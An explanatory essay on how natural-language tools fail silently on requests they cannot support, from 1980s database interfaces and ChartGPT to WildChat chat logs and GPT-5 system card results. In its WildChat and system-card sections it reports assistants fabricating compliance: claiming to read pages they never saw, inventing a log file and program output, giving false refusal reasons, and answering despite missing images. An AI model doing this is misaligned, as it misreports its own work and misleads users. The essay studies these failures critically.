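# AI tools that give wrong results for requests they do not support, and how design can warn users

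## Supported scope, and how a tool can fail outside it without showing it

A natural-language interface lets people operate software by typing or speaking ordinary sentences instead of using menus, forms or code. Such interfaces are now available for spreadsheets, databases, charting programs and office dashboards. They accept almost any sentence, but the software behind them can carry out only certain operations on certain data.

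Suppose a shop keeps a table with one row per day, recording the number of units sold and the number returned. Its assistant program can only count the entries in a column or average them. The manager types "ratio of returns to sales in March". Customers returned 93 of the 1,550 units sold that month, so the right answer is 6 per cent. But the program cannot divide one column by another. It matches "returns" to a column, "March" to a set of rows and the rest of the request to the closer of its two operations, which is averaging. It then prints 3, the average number of returns per day, and the manager reads this as 3 per cent. Nothing on the screen indicates the error, and asking for the "return rate" or for "returns divided by sales" gives the same result.

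A tool's supported scope is the set of requests it can carry out correctly, given its operations, data, access and permissions. A request is out of scope if no output of the tool would satisfy it, however the request is worded. The manager's request is out of scope because the tool cannot divide. She could still get her figure by asking for two averages (3 returns and 50 sales a day) and dividing them herself, but she would first have to know about this limit.

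A request can fall outside the scope because the tool has no operation for it, as in the shop. Much larger systems have such gaps too. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, long had no way to repeat a step an indefinite number of times. As Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch observed in *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (1995), a survey of the field's first quarter-century, this meant that some reasonable English questions could not be answered with a single SQL query. A tool may also have the operation but lack the data or the access. For example, someone may ask about salaries when the database has no salary column, or paste a web address into a chat program that has no connection to the web.

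The remaining reason is that the organisation that runs a tool may have switched a function off, or allowed only some people to use it. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's Python interpreter for GPT-4, which arrived in 2023 as an option for paying subscribers and later became a default feature. So whether users were wrong to expect the assistant to run code depended on the product, the date and the subscription. A clearer example is an employer that hides the pay column from most staff. A helpful message would depend on the reason, because a user can ask an administrator for permission but can do nothing about an operation that nobody has written.

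Ambiguous requests are a separate problem, because the tool may be able to carry out every valid reading. When Parlance, a commercial database interface in the 1995 survey, was asked for the average salary of Black and Hispanic people, it printed two tables. One gave separate averages of $42,481.81 for the 11 Black people and $45,230.00 for the 10 Hispanic people, and the other gave an average of $43,790.47 for all 21. A tool can also misread a request that it supports. Another system in the survey was given "titles of employees in los angeles" and listed the state where each employee worked, because it took "in" for the postal code of Indiana. Assuming that the database held job titles, the only fault was in how the system interpreted the request. Better language processing would have fixed that error, and a clarifying question can settle an ambiguity, but neither would help the shop manager.

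### Why a text box hides what a menu shows

Researchers met this problem soon after they first let people type questions to databases. Prototypes appeared in the late 1960s and early 1970s, the best known being LUNAR, which answered questions about chemical analyses of moon rocks. LADDER and PLANES followed in the late 1970s and Chat-80 in the early 1980s. In 1985, the firm Ovum predicted that natural-language interfaces would be a standard option for database software by 1987. In 1995, Androutsopoulos and colleagues found that people still treated them as research projects or curiosities. They attributed this partly to the success of forms and graphical interfaces and partly to problems inherent in the approach. *NLI4DB* (2025), a review of later systems, still identifies the ambiguity and variability of language as the obstacle to reading queries accurately.

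An inherent problem was that users could not see a system's limits. The 1995 survey distinguishes a system's linguistic coverage, the range of phrasings it can process, from its conceptual coverage, the range of things it has data or concepts for. A text box shows neither, so a user who gets no answer cannot tell which one is lacking. The MASQUE system could handle "What are the capitals of the countries bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden?" but failed if the user left out the second "bordering". After failures like that, some users learned to reword their questions, and they kept rewording questions about salaries even when the system held no salary data. Others gave up on questions the system could have answered if they had been phrased differently.

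*Menu-Based Natural Language Understanding*, published in 1983 by Tennant, Ross and colleagues, describes a 1980 evaluation of PLANES in which Harry Tennant saw that users often rephrased a question many times when the real problem was that the system had no data on the subject. They kept doing this even as they gained experience. Many users also came to expect so little of PLANES that they failed to solve problems the evaluators had designed to match queries it could understand.

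Menus and forms mostly avoid this problem. Users can see the options on the screen, and any query the form allows will get an answer. Tennant's group at Texas Instruments tried to keep that property with English sentences. In their system, NLMenu, the user built a sentence by picking words and phrases from lists, for example "Find color and name of parts whose color is red". After each choice, the program used its grammar to work out which words could come next and offered only those. Users couldn't enter a sentence the system was unable to process, so Tennant and colleagues could advertise a failure rate of zero.

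That zero follows from the system's design and counts only sentences the program could not process. A user might still settle for a sentence that does not express what she wanted. The group's pilot studies were encouraging on this point, since all the participants, experienced and novice, solved all their problems. When stuck, they looked through the inactive menus for hints. But these were small tests by the system's own makers, and the 1995 survey adds that searching menus becomes tedious when questions are long. In *The Commercial Application of Natural Language Interfaces*, a one-page polemic from 1986, Tennant argued that because people can type whatever they want into a text box, it makes sense only if the system can understand nearly everything they are likely to type. Where coverage is narrow, he argued, it is better to show the limits, because users then quickly find out that a question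 is impossible and give up with little frustration, or discover a possible question they had not thought of.

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, by Hutchins, Hollan and the psychologist Donald Norman, gave a more general account in the same years. It describes two gaps between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution lies between what the person intends and the actions the system makes available. The gulf of evaluation lies between the system's output and the person's understanding of it. A text box seems to close the gulf of execution, because the manager only has to type what she wants. Her difficulty is now the gulf of evaluation, because she sees only a 3 and has to work out what the program computed.

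*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) likewise observes that large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, narrow the gulf of execution and may widen the gulf of evaluation. It adds a third gap, the "gulf of envisioning", between a person's first intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with it. This gulf has three parts: not knowing what task to set so that the model can accomplish it, how to word the instructions, or what output to expect. A calculator poses little of this difficulty because its buttons fix the possible tasks in advance.

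*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the idea and recommends narrowing the gulf from both sides, with interfaces that guide users and models that understand them better. But the concept only partly fits out-of-scope requests. Subramonyam and colleagues work mainly with open-ended tasks, such as writing a toast for a friend's retirement, where a fuller prompt produces a better toast. They assume that a better prompt exists, but the manager has none to find, so advice on prompting would only prolong her search.

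### Visible and silent failures

A failure is visible when the tool shows that something went wrong, with an error message, a blank screen or a statement that it cannot process the sentence. The user loses time but knows that the request failed. Some early database interfaces also printed the cause, such as an unknown word, overly complex syntax or an unknown concept. A silent failure is a wrong or incomplete result that looks like a success.

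A program that turns every sentence into one of a few fixed outputs can easily fail silently. The 1995 survey gives the toy example of a rule that prints the capital of every country if a request contains the word "capital" and later the word "country". The rule works for "What is the capital of each country?", but it also prints the list for "Is it true that the capital of each country is Athens?" The reader can work out that the answer to the second question is no because the list shows what the program looked up, but a single number would not show this.

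Actions can fail in the same way. In another of the survey's examples, a user asks a system to change Brown's manager from Jones to Baker, and the system replies "Done." The database connects employees to managers only through their departments, so the program has made Baker the manager of the whole sales department. This also changes the manager of Smith, whom the user had not mentioned.

The old interfaces visibly rejected many out-of-scope requests because they could process only a narrow range of wording. Language models accept nearly any wording, so they have largely removed this accidental safeguard. The charting tool ChartGPT, for example, draws a chart whether or not it supports the request. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes the same problem in text-to-SQL, the translation of a question in ordinary language into a database query. Wrong answers have the same format and confident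 phrasing as right ones, and their numbers are plausible in size. Wu, who led the building of a data assistant at Apple, argues that a system "has removed the analyst and kept the uncertainty" if it is right 85 per cent of the time but does not show which answers are right.

Androutsopoulos and colleagues had already warned that a user may never notice that the system has answered a different question. They described a precaution in the TQA system, which translated its SQL query back into English and showed the user the translation. In the shop, a line reading "average returns per day, March" above the 3 would have shown which question the tool had answered.

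### Missed detections and false warnings

A tool can also run a pre-check, which assesses whether a request is supported before the tool produces any result. If the request appears unsupported, the tool can show an out-of-scope warning, which tells the user that it does not support the request. It can also abstain, which means declining to give a result that may be wrong. Any pre-check can mistakenly reject a supported request or accept an unsupported one.

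| | The tool treats the request as supported | The tool warns or declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported request** | Correct acceptance | False warning |
| **Out-of-scope request** | Missed detection | Correct warning |

A missed detection is an out-of-scope request that the tool treats as supported. It doesn't always cause a silent failure, because the program may then crash visibly. A false warning is a supported request that the tool flags or declines as unsupported. Neither error rate means much alone, because a tool can avoid all false warnings by never checking requests, or avoid all missed detections by refusing every request.

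The share of warnings that are false also depends on the mix of requests. Suppose that users make 1,000 requests, of which 100 are out of scope, and that a pre-check catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the supported ones. It misses 10 out-of-scope requests and issues 135 warnings, of which 45, or a third, are false. If out-of-scope requests were rarer, a larger share of the warnings would be false, and users who keep seeing false warnings have reason to ignore the true ones.

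A tool that avoids wrong answers can leave most questions unanswered. The database interface PRECISE was designed to answer only a defined class of questions, for which it could guarantee correctness, and to refuse the rest. *Replication and Generalization of PRECISE* (2015) reports that a rebuilt version produced no incorrect queries, but it produced queries for only 162 of 448 questions, or 36 per cent. Each of the other 286 refusals would count as a false warning only if the database could have answered the question.

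### Telling users what a tool can do, and how well

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses 168 recommendations from industry and research into 18 guidelines for designers. The first is "Make clear what the system can do", which an activity tracker follows when it lists everything it measures. The second is "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do", which means helping the user understand how often the system may make mistakes. A music service does this when it introduces its suggestions with "we think you'll like".

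The authors, most of them at Microsoft, asked 49 design practitioners to look for places where 20 popular products applied or violated each guideline. The first two guidelines were both relevant, but products often neglected the second, while the first was widely followed. Participants sometimes confused the two, so the authors later reworded them to make the difference clearer.

The good result for the first guideline is limited evidence about text boxes, because most of the features in the study had one narrow job, such as counting steps, filtering email or recommending products. A feature like that shows its scope by doing its job. Voice assistants were closer to an open text box, and one participant complained that a voice assistant gave no hint of what it could do beyond the task already requested.

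Both guidelines also apply at the start of an interaction, before the user has asked for anything. She must still work out whether a list of functions covers her request, and she cannot tell from an overall error rate whether a particular answer is wrong. Guideline 10 is the closest of the other 16 to an out-of-scope warning. It calls for the system to seek clarification or scale back its service when it is uncertain about the user's goals. It does not cover a case like the shop's, where the goal is clear but the tool has no operation for it.

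## ChartGPT: a chart for every request, supported or not

ChartGPT is a research prototype that draws charts from a table and a typed request. Tian, Cui and colleagues (2023) designed it for vague requests such as "What type of movies make the most money?", which names neither a column of the table nor a kind of chart. Its language model, Google's FLAN-T5-XL, is weak by current standards, and newer tools can carry out many requests that ChartGPT could not. But the paper, *ChartGPT*, gives the format of everything the tool could output and describes what happened when two people asked for something that format did not cover, so readers can trace the failure from the design to the user.

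### Six slots to fill

ChartGPT builds a chart by prompting the model six times in a fixed order, and each answer has to fit a slot with its own format. The model first names the columns to use, then adds a filter, such as "Price<100", if the request needs one. Next it chooses aggregations, which condense many rows into one number, from five functions: count, average, sum, maximum and minimum. The last three answers give the chart type, which columns go on the axes and which set the colour, and the sorting order.

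At each step the model receives the request, the column names and types, the first two rows of data and its answers so far. A program then combines the slots into a specification in Vega-Lite, a language for describing charts. The slots allow seven types of chart: bar, stacked bar, line, grouped line, scatter, grouped scatter and pie.

To teach the model this format, the authors fine-tuned it, or trained it further on examples of the task. They started from nvBench, a large public collection of requests paired with charts, and used GPT-3 to make the wording of many requests vaguer. Co-authors checked by hand that each chart was a reasonable answer to its request and removed pairs that did not match. The authors also left out charts that combine several tables. They used 1,538 of the remaining 1,916 examples for training. This was a sensible way to teach a model to draw good charts, but the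 right answer to every request in the training data was a chart.

In use, the model produces several candidates and ChartGPT deletes the invalid ones. A candidate is invalid if it names a column that is not in the table, if its filter is ungrammatical or does not work on the data, or if its function, chart type, axis assignment or sorting order is not permitted. The tool then draws the three most probable of the remaining candidates.

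### Tracing "gross divided by budget"

One participant in the ChartGPT user study wanted to divide the gross column of a film table by the budget column. *Model Card for ChartGPT*, the documentation released with the model, shows two rows of such a table. *From Dusk Till Dawn* earned $25.7 million on a budget of $20 million, a ratio of 1.29, and *Broken Arrow* earned $148.3 million on $65 million, a ratio of 2.28. The table below shows the request at each slot. Its last column is reconstructed from the published format, not taken from the participant's session.

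| Slot | What it can hold | A likely entry |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | Names of columns in the table | Worldwide_Gross, Production_Budget |
| Filter | Conditions on the values in a column | none |
| Aggregation | Count, average, sum, maximum or minimum of a column | none |
| Chart type | Bar, pie, line or scatter | scatter |
| Encoding | Columns or aggregated columns for the x-axis, y-axis and colour | x = Production_Budget, y = Worldwide_Gross |
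| Sort | An axis and a direction | none |

None of ChartGPT's slots can hold a division, because each of the five functions works on a single column and a filter can only keep or drop rows. "Gross" and "budget" fit into the first slot, but "divided by" does not fit anywhere, and the remaining steps turn the two columns into a scatter plot. The plot is relevant and correctly drawn, so its fault is harder to notice than an absurd chart's. A reader could get the ratios from it by reading two values off the axes for each film and dividing them, but the paper's film table has 709 rows.

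The model might have written the division anyway, for example by entering "Worldwide_Gross/Production_Budget" as a column. No column has that name, so ChartGPT would have deleted the candidate and drawn the next valid one. It would have done the same with "ratio" in the aggregation slot. A malformed entry like this may be the program's best internal sign that a request does not fit the tool, but the validity check removes it before the user sees it. A chart can pass the check without answering the request, because the check only ensures that ChartGPT can draw it.

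The model writes "none" for a step that a request does not need, but it has no equivalent entry for a step that the request needs and the tool lacks. The published design therefore implies that ChartGPT has no way to output "unsupported". The authors did not test this directly, although they report that the tool "still produced results" for requests it did not support. ChartGPT did raise errors on 7 of the 378 requests in the authors' test set, but each of those requests had a valid chart, so users could not learn the tool's scope from such an error.

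The main tests of ChartGPT could not reveal the problem, because all the requests in them came from this same set. ChartGPT beat two earlier systems, NL4DV and ncNet, both in an automatic comparison and in rankings by 12 people of charts for 15 requests. Those results show how well it handled requests it supported.

### Four abandoned requests

The problem appeared when people chose their own requests. For a separate usability study, Tian and colleagues recruited 12 participants from fields such as computer science, sports science and corporate finance. Each picked a table of films or cars and had to create at least four charts. They could reword a request, edit the answer in any slot, change the finished chart's settings or abandon the request for another.

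Participants got a satisfactory chart in 49 of the 53 logged attempts: 23 immediately, 13 after changing settings and 13 after rewording the request. They abandoned the other 4. One of those requests was contradictory because it placed two columns on the same axis. In the other 3, participants asked for something ChartGPT did not support, such as division or two bar charts side by side in a single chart.

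The 49 successes are weak evidence of how often the tool works, because the 12 participants each had to make at least four charts, which adds up to at least 48. They may also include wrong charts that participants accepted as right. The authors report how well the chart matched the request for the 26 that participants adjusted or reworded, but not for the 23 that they accepted at once.

In 10 of the 13 cases where participants reworded a request, the first chart had already matched it and the participant wanted to try something else. In the other 3, the first chart did not match, and the participants got a matching chart after one, two and three rewordings. Participants therefore had some reason to keep rewording, since it worked when the tool supported the request and nothing on the screen showed whether a request was badly phrased or unsupported.

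Two participants made impossible requests: one wanted the division, and the other wanted something that could not be drawn as a chart. (The paper does not specify which of them made the third abandoned request.) Both adjusted their inputs several times and took "quite some time" to realise that the tool did not support what they wanted. Users of the database interface PLANES had done much the same in 1980.

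This evidence is thin because it comes from two people, nobody timed them, and the paper doesn't report exactly how many times they reworded requests. The study also had no comparison group whose tool displayed a warning. The share of unsupported requests, 3 out of 53, cannot be used as an estimate for ordinary use because the participants were exploring an easy table for about half an hour and had no work of their own to finish.

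Yet the conditions made it easier to discover this quickly. The participants knew from the instructions that ChartGPT might not support a chart they wanted. They could inspect the answers behind each chart, and 10 of the 12 changed some of the answers or settings. All had made charts with other software, and on average they rated their familiarity with data visualization at 3.4 out of 5. Beginners might well take longer. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of novices who make charts with chat assistants, points out that earlier evaluations did not establish how such users judge the choices a system makes for them.

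### Two proposals for a warning

Tian and colleagues did not expect to add enough operations for ChartGPT to handle every possible request. They suggested warning users instead and outlined two ways to do so, but built neither.

One option is a pre-check that warns users about requests beyond the tool's limits. The paper does not specify how it would identify these requests. In ChartGPT, the pre-check would come before the first slot, so the participant would have read a message about the request instead of puzzling over three charts.

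The other, more concrete proposal is for the model to output one extra token (a small unit of text) with the value yes or no, to mark whether a request is related to the table and to visual analysis. The training data would include generated negative examples, which are requests where the right value is no. The published format has no answer that is not part of a chart, and this token would add one.

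As worded, though, this token would probably have accepted the division. Dividing gross by budget concerns two columns of the table and is an ordinary step in data analysis, so the correct value is yes. The token would catch a request for a poem or a weather forecast, but few people are likely to type those into a charting tool. It would be more useful for the token to record whether the six slots can express the request. To teach that distinction, the negative examples would have to be near misses, such as requests that name real columns but call for a ratio, a percentage change or a heat map. The authors had already discarded one possible source, the nvBench requests that need several tables. Such labels also go out of date, because each operation added to the tool makes some of the negative examples supported.

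### Later charting tools

The next version of ChartGPT seems to have adopted neither idea. *Model Card for ChartGPT-Llama3* documents a newer language model that the same authors trained for the same job. The card lists the same six steps, from selecting columns to sorting, and no step or token for unsupported requests.

Commercial software can fail in a similar way. *Limitations to generating data visualizations*, a help page for ServiceNow's business software, gives the example "Show me open incidents by group and state." The chart generator produces a chart for this request but breaks the incidents down only by group, ignoring state. A user who has just received a normal-looking chart has no particular reason to look for this limit on a help page. The omission is at least easier to spot than a missing division, because no states appear in the chart.

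Many newer tools have a language model write code instead of filling slots. Code can, for example, divide one column by another, so these tools support more requests, but it cannot supply missing data. *Text2Vis* (Rahman, Laskar and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,985 chart requests, of which 11 per cent have no answer, for example because the question concerns 1995 and the table begins in 2000. GPT-4o, the best of the 11 models tested, gave passing responses to 29 per cent of the answerable requests and 3 per cent of the unanswerable ones.

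However, the 3 per cent is not a detection rate, because a pass required a good chart as well as the right answer. The prompt included an instruction to answer "unanswerable" if the data gave no clear answer, but it also required code for a meaningful chart. A model could therefore correctly identify a question as unanswerable and still fail. The unanswerable group also includes ambiguous questions, which may be within scope. All the models tested are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

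A tool can decline a request only if it can output something other than a chart. *YAC* (Lange, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat assistant for finding biomedical datasets. Its language model responds to a message by calling one or more of five functions. One creates a chart, another filters the data, and a third, called "Rebuff", redirects the user when a request is impossible.

The model still has to choose that function at the right moment, and another part of YAC may make that less likely. When a check finds that a proposed chart uses a nonexistent column, the program sends the error back to the model for correction. If the user wanted data that the table lacks, the model can pass the check by substituting a column that does exist. The result would be much the same as when ChartGPT deletes an invalid candidate and draws the next one.

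Other researchers have worked on requests that are flawed but answerable. *VisInteract* (2026) is a benchmark of 1,098 such requests, in which a system can ask a simulated user what they meant. Some of the requests mention a column that does not exist. But *VisInteract* introduces the flaws only after confirming that a correct chart exists, so declining a request is always wrong. The benchmark tests how systems clarify requests, whereas the participant who wanted a division had been clear from the start.

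*VegaChat* (Hostnik and Sokolov, 2026) came closest to testing the preliminary step. It describes a charting tool from the software company JetBrains. The tool's Request Analyzer uses a language model to match the words of a request to the columns of the table, assign confidence scores and look for columns that the request needs but the table lacks. If the confidence falls below a threshold, the tool warns the user.

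The analyzer was tested on requests with known charts, after either one or all of the columns that the chart used had been removed from the table. It should give a warning in both cases and no warning when the table is complete. The requests came from NLV, a fairly simple collection, and ChartLLM, which is based on more complicated real-world charts. The results below are restated as error rates.

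| Requests | Sensitivity | False warnings | Missed detections, one column removed | Missed detections, all columns removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLV | Low | 0% | 42.9% | 25.6% |
| NLV | Medium | 0.8% | 27.6% | 13.2% |
| NLV | High | 4.0% | 23.6% | 12.6% |
| ChartLLM | Low | 17.8% | 53.4% | 31.5% |
| ChartLLM | Medium | 29.8% | 33.3% | 21.0% |
| ChartLLM | High | 36.9% | 27.4% | 16.2% |

The authors chose the low setting to avoid false warnings. On the simple requests it gave none, but it missed more than two-fifths of the cases where one column was missing. On the harder requests it gave many false warnings and also missed many cases. If one request in ten lacked a column, 1,000 requests like those in ChartLLM would produce about 47 correct warnings and 160 false ones. This comparison is a little harsh, because some requests are ambiguous even when the table is complete, and a warning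 about those may be useful.

The test covers requests for missing data but not requests for unsupported operations. An analyzer of this kind would probably not flag a request to divide gross by budget, even in a tool that cannot divide, because both columns exist. VegaChat also has unsupported operations. Hostnik and Sokolov removed six requests for geographic shapes from their main evaluation because the tool cannot draw them, but those requests would have been a good test of the warning. They also report no trial in which people used the analyzer, so their results do not show whether a warning would have shortened the search by ChartGPT's two participants.

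## What people ask chat assistants to do that they cannot: the WildChat logs

In the ChartGPT study, two people made requests that the tool could never satisfy. Chat logs contain many more such requests, from people doing their own work. O'Brien and colleagues searched WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, for messages that assumed the assistant had an ability it lacked. From April 2023 to May 2024, WildChat's creators offered free use of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In return, users agreed to share their conversations. The release that the team searched contains just over a million conversations.

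A transcript alone usually doesn't show what an assistant could do, because two products with the same model and text box may have different tools. WildChat is an exception because the source code of its chat page is public. The code sent OpenAI only the name of the model, the messages so far and a few settings that control how the model picks its words. It gave the model no browser, code interpreter or other tool, so when the assistant wrote that it had read a website, the statement was false. The page accepted and displayed only text. Users could not create accounts, so the assistant had no record of their earlier conversations.

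### Finding the requests

The team kept the 11,429 English conversations that contained a block of Python code. Relevant messages were rare, so language models did the first screening. One model checked every conversation for eight types of mistaken assumption and was told to flag anything plausible. A second model reviewed the flagged cases and discarded about half. A third proposed labels, and at least one author then read each remaining conversation alongside those labels. After the team removed duplicates and text in other languages, 754 conversations were left, and 450 of these contained at least one request that assumed an ability the assistant lacked.

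That is 4 per cent of the conversations screened, and it is a minimum because nobody read the ones the models had discarded. The labels are also based on users' wording, which does not show whether they believed the assistant could do what they asked. Someone who pastes a link may only be testing what happens. The researchers therefore left out many unclear cases, such as a request for a plot where the user seemed content with Python code that would draw it. When three of the researchers labelled the same 30 conversations, their agreement after discussion was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

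### What users asked for

Four categories account for 452 of the 478 labels. Some conversations have more than one label. In the table, an explicit refusal is a sentence such as "I cannot" anywhere in the assistant's messages. The last column gives the share of users who made that type of request in at least two conversations.

| What the request assumed | Conversations | Example | With an explicit refusal | Users who repeated it |
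|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web access | 221 | "look at this website, it shows how to create lag in mlforecast" | 25.3% | 26 of 144 (18%) |
| Calculation | 85 | "compute the integral of x^(-1/3) from 0 to 27" | 25.9% | 7 of 77 (9%) |
| Running code | 84 | "can you run the above code and test if it works" | 35.7% | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Non-text output | 62 | "make an image of a horse with 3 heads" | 62.9% | 0 of 62 |

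The four smaller categories were memory of earlier conversations (8), access to the user's computer (7), knowledge of the latest software versions (6) and a typed command to clear the conversation (5).

In many of the web requests, users gave a link as documentation for the assistant to follow. Others asked for a program to collect data from a particular page, which nobody can write reliably without seeing how the page is built. The assistant usually wrote one anyway and made up the missing details. One user gave a link to a weather dataset and asked for a program to analyse it. The code referred to columns called "Month", "Day" and "Hour", which did not exist, and it crashed. The assistant then told the user to make sure the dataset had loaded correctly. When another user asked for code to analyse a well-known table of *Titanic* passengers, the column names were right, presumably because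 that table appears often in the model's training data, which neither user could see.

Some of the 450 conversations contain no strictly out-of-scope request. A language model can add 9 and 10, for example, and can often predict what a short program will print. O'Brien and colleagues included such cases because the user was treating the assistant as a calculator or code interpreter, regardless of whether the answer was right. These models are therefore better described as unreliable at calculation than as incapable of it.

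Their mistakes could still be hard to spot. One user supplied eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The assistant wrote a program to find out, then presented two sets of four numbers as the program's output. Both sets add up to 389, but each includes a number that was not on the user's list. In another conversation, the assistant calculated the Earth's temperature as 0.6 kelvin, when the usual result is about 255, and the user went on to the next problem.

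### Five kinds of response

The paper sorts the assistant's behaviour into five types, and a single conversation can show several. The most straightforward is refusal, where the assistant says it cannot do what the user asked. The reason it gives can still be wrong. When one user wanted data from a website, the assistant said that collecting it would be unethical and against OpenAI's policies, but didn't mention that it had no web connection.

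In a qualified answer, the assistant carries out the task but adds a caveat, for example that a program may need changes to suit the site's structure. The caveat is true but leaves out the more important fact that the model never saw the site. The assistant may also switch to a substitute task. When a user asked for a drawing of a bell curve, it supplied code for drawing one. This kind of substitution is at least visible to the user, who objected that the picture should appear in the chat window.

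Fabricated compliance is a clear case of silent failure, because the assistant claims to have done what the user asked and gives no sign that it could not. One assistant listed "key points" from a page of documentation, but they described a different method from the one on the page. Another confirmed that it had set a reminder for a phone call. The fifth type is an attempt with no mention of limits, as when the assistant answers a sum without indicating how it got the result. The answer may well be correct, and usually is for easy sums, so a user who tests the assistant with easy sums will learn nothing about its limits.

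Assistants sometimes refused a request at first but gave a false answer when the user persisted. One user kept asking to see the contents of a log file that did not exist. The file's path was a placeholder from the assistant's own sample code, and the assistant at first explained this. After several more requests, it produced an invented log, a program to read it and the program's supposed output. In ChartGPT, by contrast, repeating an impossible request only wasted time.

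A search for refusal phrases such as "I am unable to" found matches in 138 of the 450 conversations, or 30.7 per cent. The rest include caveats, substitutes, correct sums and any refusals in words that the search did not cover, so not all of them were silent failures. Only refusals were counted, so how often the assistant fabricated a result is unknown.

### Does a visible failure correct the user?

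Explicit refusals were most common where success was hardest to fake, as with requests for pictures, which the assistant cannot produce. A page summary is easier to fake because the assistant can write a convincing one without having read the page. In a few conversations, it answered a request for a picture with links to images that did not exist, and the user saw at once that nothing had loaded.

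Users were more likely to repeat web requests than requests for non-text output. Of the 144 users who made a web request, 26 did so in more than one conversation, and these users accounted for nearly half of the conversations in that category. The 62 conversations about images and other non-text output came from 62 different users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that users correct their mistake when they can see a limit's effects, whereas someone who receives plausible summaries can keep pasting links indefinitely.

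Another explanation in the paper is that refused users left. Someone who was refused a picture may have gone to another service and disappeared from the logs, while someone who got an invented summary had a reason to come back. The paper concludes that its data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

If refused users had abandoned the assistant altogether, comparing users with similar numbers of conversations should remove much of the difference between the categories. The categories still differed after this adjustment, but it cannot detect someone who stayed for help with code and took only the picture requests elsewhere. The people who asked for non-text output were also the least active users, as one would expect if many had left.

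The figures for calculation fit neither account well. Explicit refusals were as rare as for web requests, but the share of users who repeated the request was only half as large. This difference may be due to chance, since only 7 of 77 users repeated a calculation request. Repeat rates may also depend on how often people need something, because a programmer has documentation to consult on every project, while few people need the same unusual picture twice. The absence of repeat requests for non-text output doesn't show that nobody makes them. If the true rate were 2 per cent, a group of 62 people would show no repeats more than a quarter of the time.

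Part of the gap in refusals comes from the labelling. The paper excluded users who were content with plotting code, which removed conversations that probably contained no refusal and so raised the refusal rate for non-text output. But the same rule applied to calculation and to running code, where the rates were far lower, so it can't explain the whole gap. A more direct test would compare, among web requests only, users who met a refusal with those who received an invented summary. The paper doesn't make this comparison.

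There is little evidence on whether people learn an assistant's limits through long use. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot during six months of 2024 and found that their habits hardly changed. The heaviest users wrote more complex messages and completed more tasks than occasional users, but they had done so from the start, so comparing experienced users with new ones would have made this difference look like learning. The study measured broad features such as task type and sentence length, so it cannot show whether anyone learned that the assistant could not open a link. Its results do make it seem less likely that users gradually correct such mistakes on their own.

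Hicke and Tomlinson also give reasons for caution about WildChat. Its users resemble Copilot's most active users, not typical ones. Because WildChat has no accounts, researchers have to treat each scrambled internet address as a person, although one person may use several addresses and several people may share one. In a later, larger release of WildChat, 2.5 million conversations came from 1.8 million addresses, or about 1.4 each, so most of these "users" had little opportunity to repeat anything.

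### How often users question an answer

Fabricated compliance does less harm if users check what they receive. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined how people replied to chat assistants in WildChat and in ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users had made public. They studied 368,644 replies to claims or recommendations that could be checked, and used a language model to classify the replies. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed or corrected the answer, in 28.7 per cent of replies overall and 25.2 per cent of those in WildChat.

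This figure doesn't measure how many users verify answers, because someone who opens the cited page or runs the code, finds no problem and moves on counts as accepting. It also leaves out the last answer in every conversation, because no message follows it. It doesn't show how many errors users caught either, since the study did not establish which answers were wrong. The labels seem fairly reliable, because one human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the replies marked as checks or challenges, though nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

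Conversations also vary widely around the average. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, over 70 per cent of the exchanges included a check or challenge. A fabricated answer is therefore far more likely to be checked or challenged in some conversations than in others.

The answers give users little basis for judging them. Nearly a third appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3 per cent contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because about a third of the phrases detected were not real appeals to authority in a small audit. Expressions of uncertainty were only slightly associated with users checking or challenging the answers. This is discouraging for the use of qualified answers as warnings, although the study shows associations, not causes.

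Refusals had a much stronger connection with checking and challenging. Relative to carrying on, users were about 1.8 times as likely to check after an answer that contained a refusal and 2.1 times as likely to challenge it, or 2.9 times if the conversation had begun as a search for information. These refusals include those made on policy grounds, so the result isn't specific to missing abilities. Still, it suggests that users don't always accept a refusal. Some WildChat users also insisted that the assistant could do what it had just declined to do. This wasn't unreasonable, since the assistant sometimes gave in and sometimes denied abilities it did have.

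### Newer assistants

Many current assistants can search the web, run code and make images, so they would support most of the WildChat requests that the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could not. The problem returns whenever a tool is missing, broken or switched off by an employer. Developers have tested some of these situations.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training meant to stop the model from falsely claiming to have completed a task. The company gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, for example with a disabled browser or a missing image, and rewarded it for stating that it could not complete them. It then measured how often answers misrepresented the model's actions or reasoning. On questions about charts whose images the testers had removed, the rate was 87 per cent for the earlier model o3 and 9 per cent for GPT-5. When the browsing tool failed, the rates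 were 61 and 11 per cent.

The improvement did not carry over to every situation. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, compares GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1 on prompts with missing images. When the prompt set strict rules for the output, such as "Only output an integer", GPT-5.2 answered anyway 88.8 per cent of the time, up from 34.3 per cent for GPT-5.1. Under looser rules it did so 54 per cent of the time, up from 34.1 per cent. OpenAI says the newer model prioritised following the format over declining to answer. ChartGPT had a similar problem, because its six slots had no place for "unsupported". A developer who requires a bare number from a model, perhaps to fill a spreadsheet cell, may remove its only way to report a problem.

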